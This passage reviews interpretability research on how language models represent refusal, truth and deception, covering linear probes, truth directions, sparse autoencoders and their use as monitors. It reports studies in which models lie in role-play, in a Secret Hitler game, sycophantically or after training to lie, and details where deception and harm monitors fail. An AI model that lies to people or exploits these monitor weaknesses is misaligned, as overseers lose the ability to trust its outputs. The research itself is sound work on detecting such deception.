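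Base models, which haven't had safety training, and some altered models showed a separation of only 0.5 to 1.4σ. Other altered models had a larger separation, but the direction had rotated, which the second check can detect. AMS was right about 10 of the 14 models (71%) when each was tested with thresholds set on the other 13. With so few models, one more error would have lowered this to 64%. The individual measurements were also noisy, with a typical 95% confidence interval 3.4σ wide. Models with a larger separation tended to comply with fewer harmful requests, but the correlation was moderate (−0.55).

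The AMS scanner's documented failure fits the distinction between harmfulness and refusal. The scanner missed an altered model that complied with harmful requests 97% of the time but had a separation of 5.45σ and an unchanged safety direction. The model's activations still distinguished harmful from harmless content, but the distinction no longer led to refusals, so measuring harmfulness alone would not have helped. Zhao and colleagues had also found that the representation of harmfulness hardly changed in models they trained to accept harmful instructions. In other cases, harmful and benign concepts become entangled in the representation itself, and *Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention* describes a training method for such cases.

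## How models represent truth and deception

Several teams have found a direction in a language model's activations that separates true statements from false ones, but others have found that such directions stop working on new kinds of statement. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) traces the dispute to a classifier that Azaria and Mitchell trained in 2023 to recognise true statements. Levinstein and Herrmann found that it was no longer accurate when they added the word "not" to the statements, and concluded that it had learned something that only correlated with truth in its training data.

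### Negation and the general truth direction

Marks and Tegmark tested Llama-2 models on simple statements about facts the models had very probably learned, such as the locations of cities. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers classified Spanish-to-English translations with over 95% accuracy. Truth directions also seemed to affect the models' outputs. Marks and Tegmark gave the 70B model a false translation followed by "This statement is:" and added a truth direction to its activations, derived from statements about cities and the negations of those statements. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labels the false statement TRUE as confidently as it would a true one, the effect was 0.81. But a direction for likely versus unlikely text, which classified true and false statements poorly, had an effect of 0.68, so changing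 a model's output in this way doesn't show that a direction represents truth specifically.

Negation remained a problem. In some layers, the direction that separated true from false statements about cities was perpendicular to the one that separated their negations. Bürger and colleagues explained this with two directions. They model the activation for a statement as

a = μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction t_G always points from false to true. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

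In this model, the difference between true and false statements is 2(t_G + t_P) for affirmative statements and 2(t_G − t_P) for negated ones. A difference-of-means probe trained on affirmative statements therefore points along t_G + t_P, and how it ranks negated statements depends on the sign of

(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If t_G is longer than t_P, the probe also works on negations. If the two are equally long, it performs at chance on negations, and if t_P is longer, it ranks false negations above true ones. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels t_P and leaves t_G.

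All three outcomes occur within a single model. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) measured how much truth-related variation each direction explains at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38% and the general one about 10%, and around there a probe trained on affirmative statements had an AUROC near 0 on negations. At layer 12, where Bürger and colleagues had measured, each explained about a third. In the middle layers, the general direction explained more than the polarity-sensitive one, and the probe worked on negations too. Marks and Tegmark had seen the same sequence in Llama-2-13B, where the directions for statements and their negations were first opposite, then perpendicular, then aligned.

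The polarity-sensitive direction may represent something like close association. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated in both "Beijing is in China", which is true, and "Beijing is not in China", which is false. Marks and Tegmark found that the truth of statements about cities had a correlation of 0.85 with the probability the 70B model assigned to the text, but the correlation was −0.63 for the negated statements.

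Failure on negation is therefore weak evidence against a general truth direction, since using a different layer or more varied training data can fix it. Bürger and colleagues also tested a detector based on t_G on lies that Llama-3-8B told in role-play, for example as an estate agent under pressure to sell a termite-infested house. The detector classified 49 clear lies and 55 clear truths with 95% accuracy, compared with 79% for logistic regression. Its accuracy was lower, at 75%, on statements joined with "and" or "or". After they removed both directions, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it didn't work on other topics. The network thus seems to have some truth-related features specific to one topic.

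### Harder tasks and other meanings of "truth"

Truth directions also become unreliable when the model has to work something out. Poulis and colleagues tested statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. On these statements, a probe trained on the same kind of statement reached an AUROC of 0.82, but one trained on two-city versions reached only 0.57. Probes trained on arithmetic with two operations scored below 0.65 on arithmetic with three. The harder statements were also longer, which may explain some of the drop. None of the four models had more than about 9 billion parameters, so larger models might do better.

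When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the truth directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to those found without the question, and probes trained on arithmetic transferred better to simple facts. The question may make the model judge correctness more uniformly across subjects.

*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports that directions for correctness on question-answering tasks about science, biology and common misconceptions were nearly perpendicular in five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. No pair had a cosine above 0.31. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports a similar result, and also that probes trained on all tasks but one did not work well on the remaining task.

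A model that gives a wrong answer because it doesn't know the right one isn't lying. Marks and Tegmark explicitly excluded correct question answering from what they meant by truth. Some of the disagreement may come from researchers using "truth" to mean different things: the truth of a statement the model reads, the correctness of its own answer, or its honesty.

### The truthfulness spectrum

Ying and colleagues proposed that general and specific truth directions exist side by side. On their truthfulness spectrum hypothesis, some directions work for every kind of truth, others for a few kinds, and others for only one. Their main experiments used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and seven new datasets:

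| Kind of truth or lie | Honest example | Dishonest example |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides | A triangle has four sides |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes | Humans have 24 pairs |
| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly | Peter Pan cannot fly |
| Ethical | Calling a wrong action wrong | Calling it not wrong |
| Sycophantic lying | Keeping an answer that the user shares | Dropping it for the user's answer |
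| Expectation-inverted lying | A false statement, when told to play a dishonest person | A true statement, under the same instruction |

Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind of data. Probes for the first five kinds transferred to one another's data and to some older tests of deception, but scored only about 0.55 on both sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies.

In the expectation-inverted case, the labels are reversed, so a true statement counts as a lie because it violates what the user asked for. A probe that tracked literal truth would score near 0, and one that tracked whether the model was doing what the user expected would score near 1. The score of 0.55 means the probes tracked neither consistently. The probe trained on expectation-inverted lies scored 0.28 on the ordinary kinds of truth, so it had partly learned literal truth with the sign reversed.

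The probe trained on all the domains together did about as well on each domain as the best individual probe. Because it also succeeded on the inverted lies, the dishonest instruction must change how the network represents a statement. If truth shifted activations by the same vector with and without that instruction, any direction that ranked ordinary statements correctly would rank the inverted ones backwards.

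### Comparing probes with the Mahalanobis cosine

The low cosines between truth directions look like strong evidence that truth is diffuse, but the ordinary cosine can be misleading for fitted probes. Suppose activations have two axes, and one probe has weights (1, 3) while the other has weights (1, −3). Their cosine is

(1·1 + 3·(−3)) / (√10·√10) = −0.8

so they seem nearly opposite. But suppose activations have a variance of 100 on the first axis and only 0.01 on the second. The probes then disagree only about an axis on which inputs hardly differ. The Mahalanobis cosine takes this into account by weighting the comparison by the covariance matrix Σ of the test data:

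cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) · √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

With no covariance between the two axes, this gives (100 − 0.09)/(100 + 0.09) = 0.998. If the activations are normally distributed and both probes have their thresholds at the mean, they classify only about 2% of inputs differently.

Ying and colleagues found that the activations in their data varied mainly along fewer than 100 or 200 of the 8,192 dimensions, so a probe's weights matter little in the thousands of others. The ordinary cosine between the definitional and empirical probes was near zero, yet the definitional probe had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts. Across all pairs of datasets, the Mahalanobis cosine predicted how well probes transferred with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine.

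This near-perfect prediction is less surprising than it sounds, because the Mahalanobis cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. The numerator of the formula is the covariance of the scores, and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations. If one probe was trained on the test domain and ranks its examples almost perfectly, another probe with correlated scores will rank them well too. The measure helps explain why a probe transfers, but using it to predict how the probe will do on a new kind of lie requires a second probe trained on that kind. Anyone with the labels to train the second probe could measure the first probe's AUROC directly.

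*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* compares directions using the ordinary cosine, which counts differences even along axes on which the data hardly vary. Its perpendicular directions are therefore weaker evidence of a difference, since they might be more alike in practice than they look. This problem affects difference-of-means directions less than fitted probes, because two group means can't lie far apart along an axis on which the data hardly vary. The failure to transfer to a task left out of training is stronger evidence, because it doesn't depend on any cosine.

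### Erasing truth directions

Ying and colleagues searched for both general and domain-specific directions by training a probe, ablating its direction from every activation, training a new probe on what was left, and repeating. They first trained on all the domains together and found five perpendicular directions that worked across domains. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on lies about insider trading. They then removed directions shared by smaller groups of domains and searched each domain separately, finding directions that were accurate in their own domain and near chance elsewhere.

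Do the five general directions show that the domains have something in common? As in the earlier example of subtypes on separate axes, a probe along (1, 1, 1) works for three domains in which truth shifts activations by (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Ablating that direction leaves the shifts

(⅔, −⅓, −⅓), (−⅓, ⅔, −⅓) and (−⅓, −⅓, ⅔)

These add up to zero, so no second probe can give all three a positive score. One private direction per domain can therefore produce only one "general" direction, whereas Ying and colleagues found five. But a domain may have many private directions. If each domain had five, a researcher could build five general directions, each combining one private direction from every domain. This explanation is plausible because Ying and colleagues found four specific directions in each domain even after removing the shared ones. They also raise the possibility that general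 directions are sums of specific ones.

The specific directions could also reflect how the statements were worded. A language model wrote most of the true and false statements, and the false ones in each domain may share quirks of phrasing. A probe could use such a quirk to score well in that domain but not in others.

In a second experiment, Ying and colleagues looked for truth directions shared by some domains but not all. They used LEACE, a method that changes activations as little as possible while making a chosen label unreadable to any linear probe. They erased the truth of one kind of statement and retrained the probes on the other kinds. The retrained probes still worked perfectly on their own data, but transferred well to some domains and failed completely on others. These results fit partial overlap between domains, because erasing a single universal direction would have made truth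 unreadable in every domain, while erasing a direction specific to one domain would have left transfer between the others unchanged. When Ying and colleagues estimated how much was shared by which domains, the largest parts were shared by groups of three to six.

### Effects of post-training

Sycophantic lying was closer to the other kinds before post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and converse. Ying and colleagues compared chat models with their base versions, which hadn't gone through this stage. Probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B. In the chat versions, this fell to 0.62 for Llama-70B and 0.59 for Llama-8B. The smallest Llama model showed the same trend, but two Qwen models showed it only when the researchers penalised large probe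 weights more strongly.

Ying and colleagues suggest that this change in geometry may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The comparison can't establish that, since post-training changes many things at once. A monitoring probe tested on one version of a model may do worse after further training. Even 0.74 is too low for a useful detector of sycophancy, so the separation was already only partial in the base models.

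### General directions are worse for steering

If the general direction were the model's own representation of truth, steering along it should affect how the model answers factual questions. Ying and colleagues tested this on Llama-8B with 1,024 questions. For each, they measured the difference in log-probability between the correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Steering along directions specific to one domain increased this difference by 0.05 on average, raising the odds of the correct answer relative to the wrong one by about 5%. Steering along the general direction reduced it by 0.07.

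The specific directions were better for steering, but the effects were small and the comparison wasn't quite even. Most of the specific directions came from factual datasets, and the test questions were also factual, whereas the general direction also had to fit sycophantic lies. The direction specific to sycophancy lowered the score even more than the general one. The result may reflect the match between training data and test questions more than generality. It is at least consistent with a general direction that probes can read but the model doesn't use.

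### Matching probes to types of deception

If deception has many directions, a monitor might do better with a separate probe for each type of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* tests this idea with 2,000 probes trained in different ways, all on pairs of honest and dishonest prompts followed by the same reply. The researchers generally cut the reply off before it became true or false, as in "The blue whale is the..."

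In Gemma-2-9B, the choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' AUROC. The layer explained 2.7%, the set of facts 2.5%, and the choice of tokens 0.6%. In Llama-3.3-70B, the choice of prompts explained 71.0%. The researchers conclude that such probes detect an intention to deceive rather than the content of what the model says. But these percentages depend on how widely each factor varied. All the facts were short statements, so the experiment doesn't show that content would matter as little in, say, a long negotiation.

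The researchers then wrote prompts for 16 types of deception, including bluffs, white lies, concealment and forgery, and tested the probes on ten datasets:

| Probe | Mean AUROC over ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Generic honest and deceptive prompts | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on validation data | 0.721 |
| Best matching probe for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

The last figure overstates what a monitor could achieve, because the researchers picked the winner for each dataset by its score on that dataset, and some winners will have been lucky. If 16 probes were equally good and their measured AUROCs differed only by independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.03, the best would look about 0.05 better than the average. The researchers chose the best single probe using 150 examples from only three of the datasets, so they might have found a better one with a larger validation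 set. Both effects exaggerate the advantage of matching.

The probe that did best on one half of a dataset also did best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% expected by chance, so luck doesn't fully explain which probe does best. But choosing a probe this way requires labelled examples of the kind of lie one wants to detect. In practice, someone would have to choose the probe from a description of the threat instead.

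The researchers tested this on synthetic data, where they knew the type of deception in advance. The matching probe ranked among the top three for its type in 8 of 16 cases, compared with about three expected by chance if 16 probes were compared. The matching probe also beat the generic probe in 12 of 16 cases. Matching therefore helps, but unreliably, and the test was favourable because the model had been told to deceive, as in the training data.

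The 16 probes also overlapped a great deal. Scores from the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies had an average correlation of 0.85. The probes fell into four groups, one of which contained only counterfeiting. Human names for kinds of deception are evidently a poor guide to how many directions the model has. The differences between the groups can still matter. In one test, the model played a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, and it answered a question about the 737 MAX truthfully. The generic probe flagged the answer as deceptive, perhaps because a spokesperson would be expected to lie, while the probe for overt lies classified it as honest.

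### Spontaneous and instructed deception

A monitor needs to catch spontaneous lies as well as the instructed lies that most probes learn from. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compares the two in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In the spontaneous setting, the prompt gave the model facts and a reason to hide them but did not tell it to deceive. A second language model judged whether each reply was honest, fabricated something or left something out.

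The difference-of-means directions for the two settings had a cosine of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, where random directions would typically have about 0.01. Like the refusal directions for different categories, they seem to have a large common part and a large private one. Probes transferred between settings, though not equally well in both directions:

| Trained on | AUROC on spontaneous deception | AUROC on instructed deception |
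|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous deception | 0.981 | 0.999 |
| Instructed deception | 0.918 | 1.000 |

The score of 0.918 is encouraging but somewhat optimistic, because it comes from the best combination of token positions that Luikham tried. When probes had to distinguish honesty, fabrication and omission, those trained on instructed deception correctly identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions. They identified over 99% of honest replies, so their usual mistake was to classify a lie as honest. Probes trained on spontaneous deception correctly identified at least 92% of every class in the instructed setting.

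Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces than instructed deception, so a probe that can detect the subtle traces will also detect the obvious ones. Instructed examples may also make the task too easy, because a probe can succeed by detecting the instruction rather than the deception.

For steering, the advantage mostly reversed. Adding the direction from instructed deception raised the average fabrication score of replies to spontaneous prompts from 6 to 85 out of 100, while the direction from spontaneous deception raised it to 46. The best directions for steering came from the last token of the prompt. At that position, a probe could barely detect spontaneous deception (AUROC 0.60), and at the layer Luikham used for probing, the directions from the two settings were almost perpendicular. As with refusal, very different directions can cause the same behaviour, so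 successful steering in both settings doesn't mean that the settings share a single direction.

### Diffuse deception or narrow training data?

These failures may mean that deception is diffuse, or that it has a general direction that probes miss because their training data are too narrow. A controlled game in *The Truth Was Never Gone* shows how badly narrow data can mislead a probe. A model has a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The true bit and the required answer are always the same with allies and opposite with rivals, so a probe trained only on conversations with allies might learn either one.

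In a Gemma-2-9B model trained with rewards to play this game, the probe trained on ally conversations had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival ones. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations, though it also had more training examples. A linear probe could therefore still read the truth when the model lied, which shows that a score far below chance can come from an ambiguity in the training labels. Because the prompt stated the bit outright, the experiment doesn't test whether models keep track of truths they have to infer.

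*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025) found that linear probes could predict whether a model would label ordinary factual statements "True" or "False", even when it had been told to answer incorrectly. If a model always answers honestly in the training data, those data can't show whether a probe has learned to detect the truth or the model's answer.

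If narrow training data were the only problem, a probe trained on many kinds of truth and lies should also work on a kind left out. Tests of this have had mixed results. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained probes on more than 40 datasets and found much better transfer to new tasks than with a single dataset, which they took as support for a universal direction. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* reports large drops in performance on every task left out, but its probes were trained on far fewer tasks. The variety of training data may explain the different results, though the studies also differ in what they count as truth.

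For lies, the clearest evidence of this kind comes from Al Zami and colleagues, who used a benchmark of lies produced by models. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on all but one dataset had a mean AUROC of about 0.92 on the held-out dataset, excluding lies about what the model knows. They also built a direction without any labelled lies, by subtracting the model's mean activation when playing honest characters from its mean when playing deceptive ones. This direction did equally well in the same comparison. Two such different methods probably wouldn't both work this well if the lies had nothing in common.

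The lies about knowledge, in which a model denies knowing something hazardous, behaved differently. Nearly all of them were denials such as "I do not know the answer", and checking whether a reply was a denial gave an AUROC of 0.916 without using activations. When Al Zami and colleagues added characters who falsely deny knowledge, the new direction ranked these lies better, but mainly because it had picked up the wording. Among replies with identical wording, it separated lies from honest denials in Llama no better than random directions. A direction for whether the model knew the answer did separate them in two of four models, and narrowly in a third. This kind of lie looks like a conjunctive concept that combines a denial with knowledge of the answer, and a general deception direction misses the knowledge.

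Other kinds of instructed lies have much in common. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on English lies perfectly detected lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German, and that probes transferred between lies told in role-play and lies told in a bluffing game. Differences in reply length could explain some of the transfer between model families, but they are a less plausible explanation for the transfer between languages.

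*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested lie detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, a far wider range than in most of this research. When prompts elicited the lies, every detector improved as models became more capable. But every detector that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on 13 models that had been trained to lie and whose hidden beliefs the researchers had checked. A language model that read the suspect model's reasoning remained accurate, partly because the researchers had selected beliefs that were visible in that reasoning.

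Narrow training data therefore explain some probe failures, including those on negation and scores far below chance. They explain less convincingly why probes trained on other lies tend to miss sycophantic lies, denials of knowledge and trained lying. Deception seems to have a common component that covers many instructed and role-played lies, while other subtypes fall partly or wholly outside it. That makes deception diffuse by the definition used here, even though a probe trained on every known subtype can perform well. This conclusion could still change for sycophancy if a probe trained on dozens of other kinds of lie, but no sycophantic ones, detected sycophantic lies.

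## Whether sparse features isolate a safety concept

A probe learns from examples that people choose, so it may miss any kind of lie they left out. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its directions from ordinary, unlabeled text, so it might find a direction for deception that covers lies nobody thought to collect. Researchers have tested SAEs on harmful intent, lying and many simpler concepts, mostly in open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters.

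### Why one might expect a deception feature

Training rewards an SAE for reconstructing activations accurately and penalises it, at a rate λ, for the number or total strength of the features it uses. The encoder computes the strength for each dictionary entry by taking a weighted sum of the activation's components and replacing negative results with zero. All the directions have length 1, because otherwise the SAE could avoid the penalty by using long directions and tiny strengths.

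Suppose every lie shifts the activation by the same vector, whatever the lie is about. If an SAE dictionary entry points along that vector, the SAE can reconstruct the shift with one active feature instead of several. Training should therefore give a compact concept its own feature, even without labels marking which texts contain lies. A monitor could watch that feature, and people could check what it responds to by reading the texts that activate it most.

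Some researchers hoped to go further and use a complete dictionary to check every feature for safety. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team finds this plan in the work of Elhage and colleagues, among others. The plan assumes that the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis is true and that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. The writer accepts that many concepts are directions but doubts both assumptions.

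One of its examples is a model that represents three colours and three shapes separately. Six features would describe this model, but a larger dictionary might learn nine, one for each combination, such as "red circle". With enough features, an SAE could memorise its training data, one feature per example. So a larger dictionary may only divide the same concepts more finely.

### Splitting and absorption

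Feature splitting is the division of one feature into several narrower ones. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied it in Gemma-2-2B, using Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. They chose a concept with a clear right answer, the first letter of a word. One SAE had separate features for words that start with a lowercase "l" and with a capital "L". This kind of splitting does little harm, because a probe can use both features. To detect splitting, they trained probes on one feature, then two, and so on, and looked for a jump in accuracy when they added a feature.

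Absorption is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues found a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S" but was inactive on the word "short", where a feature specific to that word was active instead. This happens because absorption lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose the activation for "short" is s + t, where s is the direction for "starts with S", t is the direction for everything else about the word, and the two are perpendicular unit vectors. If the SAE has a separate feature for each direction, both have strength 1, and the penalty on total strength is 2λ. If it replaces t with the merged direction (s + t)/√2, that feature alone reconstructs the activation perfectly with strength √2, and the penalty falls to about 1.41λ. Since t never occurs without s, the replacement doesn't worsen reconstruction or raise the penalty on other inputs.

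Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a small SAE with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then made one feature, present in 5% of inputs, occur only alongside another, present in 25%. The SAE's entry for the more common feature stopped responding whenever the rarer one was present, so it missed a fifth of the common feature's occurrences.

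In the Gemma SAE, the "short" feature pointed only slightly towards "starts with S", with a cosine of 0.12, but it activated about five times as strongly on that word as the main feature did on others. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. After Chanin and colleagues removed the part of it that pointed towards "starts with S", ablating the rest had no significant effect. They found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested, and changing the dictionary size or sparsity didn't prevent it. No single feature in any of the Gemma SAEs recognised first letters as well as a linear probe did.

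The same thing could easily happen to deception. Suppose a network represents every lie with one shared direction, and lies about insider trading also have their own direction. The SAE may merge the shared direction into its insider-trading feature, leaving a "deception" feature that is inactive on those lies. A linear probe would still work because the activation contains the shared direction. An inactive feature is therefore weak evidence that a concept is diffuse.

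### Capture, tiling and dilution

Concepts that vary smoothly pose a further problem, since no single direction represents all their values. The days of the week, which several models arrange in a circle, are one example. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes how an SAE might divide such a concept.

The neatest outcome is capture, in which one small group of features reconstructs the whole circle. Imagine a triangle drawn around the circle so that each side just touches it, in a plane some distance from the origin. Any point inside a triangle is a weighted average of the corners, so three features that point to the corners can reconstruct all seven days. If one corner lies in Monday's direction, the weights are

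Monday: 0.67, 0.17, 0.17

Thursday: 0.03, 0.61, 0.36

All three features are active on both days, and none of them means "Monday" or "Thursday". Only their combination identifies the day.

In tiling, each feature covers a small part of the circle, so there might be one feature per day. Such features are easy to label, but nothing in the dictionary shows that the days form a circle. In dilution, which lies between these extremes, many features overlap. Some respond to one day and others to several, and no small group accounts for the whole circle.

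Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and measured how well small groups of features could reconstruct known curved shapes. The reconstructions kept improving until the groups had far more features than the shapes had dimensions, which indicates dilution. Most of the SAEs represented calendar years with some features for the decade and others for the last digit, which were active once every ten years. In artificial data made from 48 known shapes, SAEs captured the shapes best when they used about four features per input. Using fewer features broke the shapes into unrelated pieces, and using more diluted them.

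To recover the groups, Bhalla and colleagues looked at which features are active together. They set sᵢ to +1 when feature i is active and −1 when it isn't, and fitted the Ising model, which physicists use for interacting magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

Here hᵢ reflects how often feature i is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures how strongly features i and j tend to be active together, or to exclude each other, after accounting for all the other features. Captured shapes produce positive couplings, because the same features are always active together. Tiled shapes produce strong negative couplings, because the Tuesday feature is off when the activation represents Monday. Diluted shapes produce a mixture of the two. The method therefore groups features with strong couplings of either sign.

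Comparing the features' directions wouldn't work as well, since features in the same group may be nearly perpendicular. In a small test with nine features for colours, days and temperatures, the couplings separated the groups clearly, but the cosines between directions didn't. Applied to a whole dictionary, the method found groups for temperature, colour, political bias and uncertainty in scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues nevertheless call recovering groups this way unreliable, because features that respond to several things blur the couplings. They didn't look for a safety concept. If harm varies smoothly in severity, as temperature does, the SAE might spread it over many features, and the best single feature would capture only part of it.

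### SAE probes against ordinary probes

A group of features might make a good probe even if none of them is perfect. A probe that uses only a few meaningful features can fit fewer accidental patterns in its training data, so it might generalise better than one that uses thousands of axes.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes built on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features with five standard methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks, applied to the activations of Gemma-2-9B. They used 113 classification tasks, from recognising basketball players to detecting front-page headlines. For each task, they ranked SAE features by how much their average strength differed between positive and negative examples, kept the top 16 or 128, and fitted logistic regression to them.

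Kantamneni and colleagues used validation data to pick the best method for each task, then tested whether including SAE probes among the choices improved the final test scores. This avoided the lucky advantage SAEs would have had if they had tried many and reported the best test score. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement with as few as two training examples or with classes as unbalanced as 5 to 95. When they mislabelled some training examples, SAE probes did worse on average than logistic regression.

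On eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, for example by being in another language, SAE probes often generalised worse than logistic regression. One probe for the phrase "living room" used eight features, including one for scientific equipment. Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank the eight by relevance and kept only the first, which raised the AUROC on the test data by 0.024. The same method raised it by 0.052 on a second task, but a third task seemed to need all eight features. Irrelevant features therefore explain some of the failures to generalise.

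The best-known negative result concerns harmful intent. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on probes for Gemma 2 9B meant to recognise harmful requests hidden inside jailbreaks. They trained the probes on four jailbreaks and tested them on two others, using prompts from different sources. Some of the harmless prompts also contained harmful text, such as a dangerous request that the model only had to repeat in capital letters, so a probe couldn't succeed by detecting dangerous words alone.

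An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on new jailbreaks. SAE probes that used one feature couldn't fit the training set. With five or more features, they closed most of the gap with the linear probe on familiar data, and with about 20 they fitted that data almost perfectly. On the new jailbreaks, however, they remained clearly worse than the linear probe. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of that gap.

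Smith and colleagues had expected a few meaningful features to transfer better than a direction fitted to thousands of axes, but they transferred worse. When linear probes were also trained on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, AUROC fell by about 0.002 on familiar data and by 0.048 on the new data. The SAE had evidently discarded information that mattered little for familiar prompts but more for new ones.

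The comparison was slightly unfair to the SAEs, because Smith and colleagues had used them to clean the data. One of the best features in an early version of the data responded to question marks, which is how they discovered that only the harmless prompts contained questions. If they hadn't corrected this, the linear probe might have learned the same shortcut. But Kantamneni and colleagues could find similar flaws without an SAE by looking at the texts that a linear probe scored highest.

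Results for lying are closer. Smith and colleagues mention a test by Apollo Research in which linear probes detected deception better than SAE probes did. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) found in *Beyond Liars' Bench* that the two performed about equally in Gemma-2-27B. Matching a linear probe may not mean much on this benchmark, though, because logistic regression on the activations of a different model, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, had an average AUROC of only 0.47 across four kinds of lie.

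*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) tested how well SAE features and linear probes detect whether a question can be answered from the information given. On reading-comprehension questions in Gemma 2, the best single SAE features had an accuracy of about 0.8 and linear probes about 0.9. The paper also tested both on other data, including equations with missing values and questions about invented celebrities. Some features worked well on these too, but they weren't always the ones that had worked best on reading comprehension. Combining features improved accuracy on reading comprehension, but did no better than the best single feature on the other data. Linear probes were also unreliable, and did badly on the celebrity questions. Since neither method worked reliably, answerability looks more diffuse than harmful intent did in the DeepMind test.

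### Features labelled "deception"

A language model labels most SAE features based on the texts on which they are most active. Searching a dictionary for "deception" therefore returns many features. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) checked in *The Secret Agenda* whether these features respond when a model lies.

One study used a game adapted from Secret Hitler, a party game in which some players hide which side they are on. The model is given a transcript of the first rounds and the role of secret leader of one faction. The other players then ask which side it is on. The rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them, and telling the truth will probably lose the game. All 38 models in the main experiment lied at least once.

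In Gemma 2, features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" were inactive in most of the lies. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions was reliably active. DeLeeuw and colleagues also steered Llama-3.3-70B with more than 100 features related to deception. Turning them down as far as possible didn't stop the lies, and neither did turning them up. Turning down a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas.

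One plausible explanation is that these features represent deception as a topic. Labels based on ordinary text often come from passages about betrayal in novels or lies in politics, and a model that calmly claims to be on the other side isn't writing about betrayal. The failure of steering is harder to interpret because, if an SAE has divided deception among many features, changing one at a time may do little, whether or not the model has a general direction for lying.

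DeLeeuw and colleagues got a more positive result in a second experiment. They wrote 149 prompts that tempted a model to trade on inside information, and compared replies in which it made the trade with replies in which it refused. When they used all the SAE features, labeled or not, to plot the replies in two dimensions, the two groups visibly separated. They found this with SAEs for both an 8-billion- and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

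The plot may not show anything about deception, because a model that makes an illegal trade hasn't necessarily lied to anyone. The features that differed most between the groups included "financial trading transactions" and "trade execution code patterns", as one would expect if only one group's replies made trades. DeLeeuw and colleagues describe all their findings as preliminary, and some models in the game had as few as two trials. The experiments show that labels are an unreliable way to find a deception feature, but such a feature may still exist.

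### Personal data as a favourable case

SAE probes have done better at finding personal data. The interpretability company Goodfire built a filter for the Japanese firm Rakuten that detects names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to AI agents. For privacy reasons, the filter had to be trained on artificial data but work on real messages in English and Japanese. According to Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, probes on SAE features from Llama-3.1-8B lost much less accuracy on the real messages than probes on the raw activations, and Rakuten put the SAE version into use.

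Goodfire was surprised by this result, given the earlier failures, and offers several explanations. The change from artificial to real data may have been larger than in other tests. Its dictionary had eight entries per activation dimension, while earlier work mostly had 32, and this may have reduced feature splitting. The probes also classified individual tokens instead of whole prompts. Much of the text was Japanese, which Llama handles less well, and SAE probes had no advantage on the English text alone.

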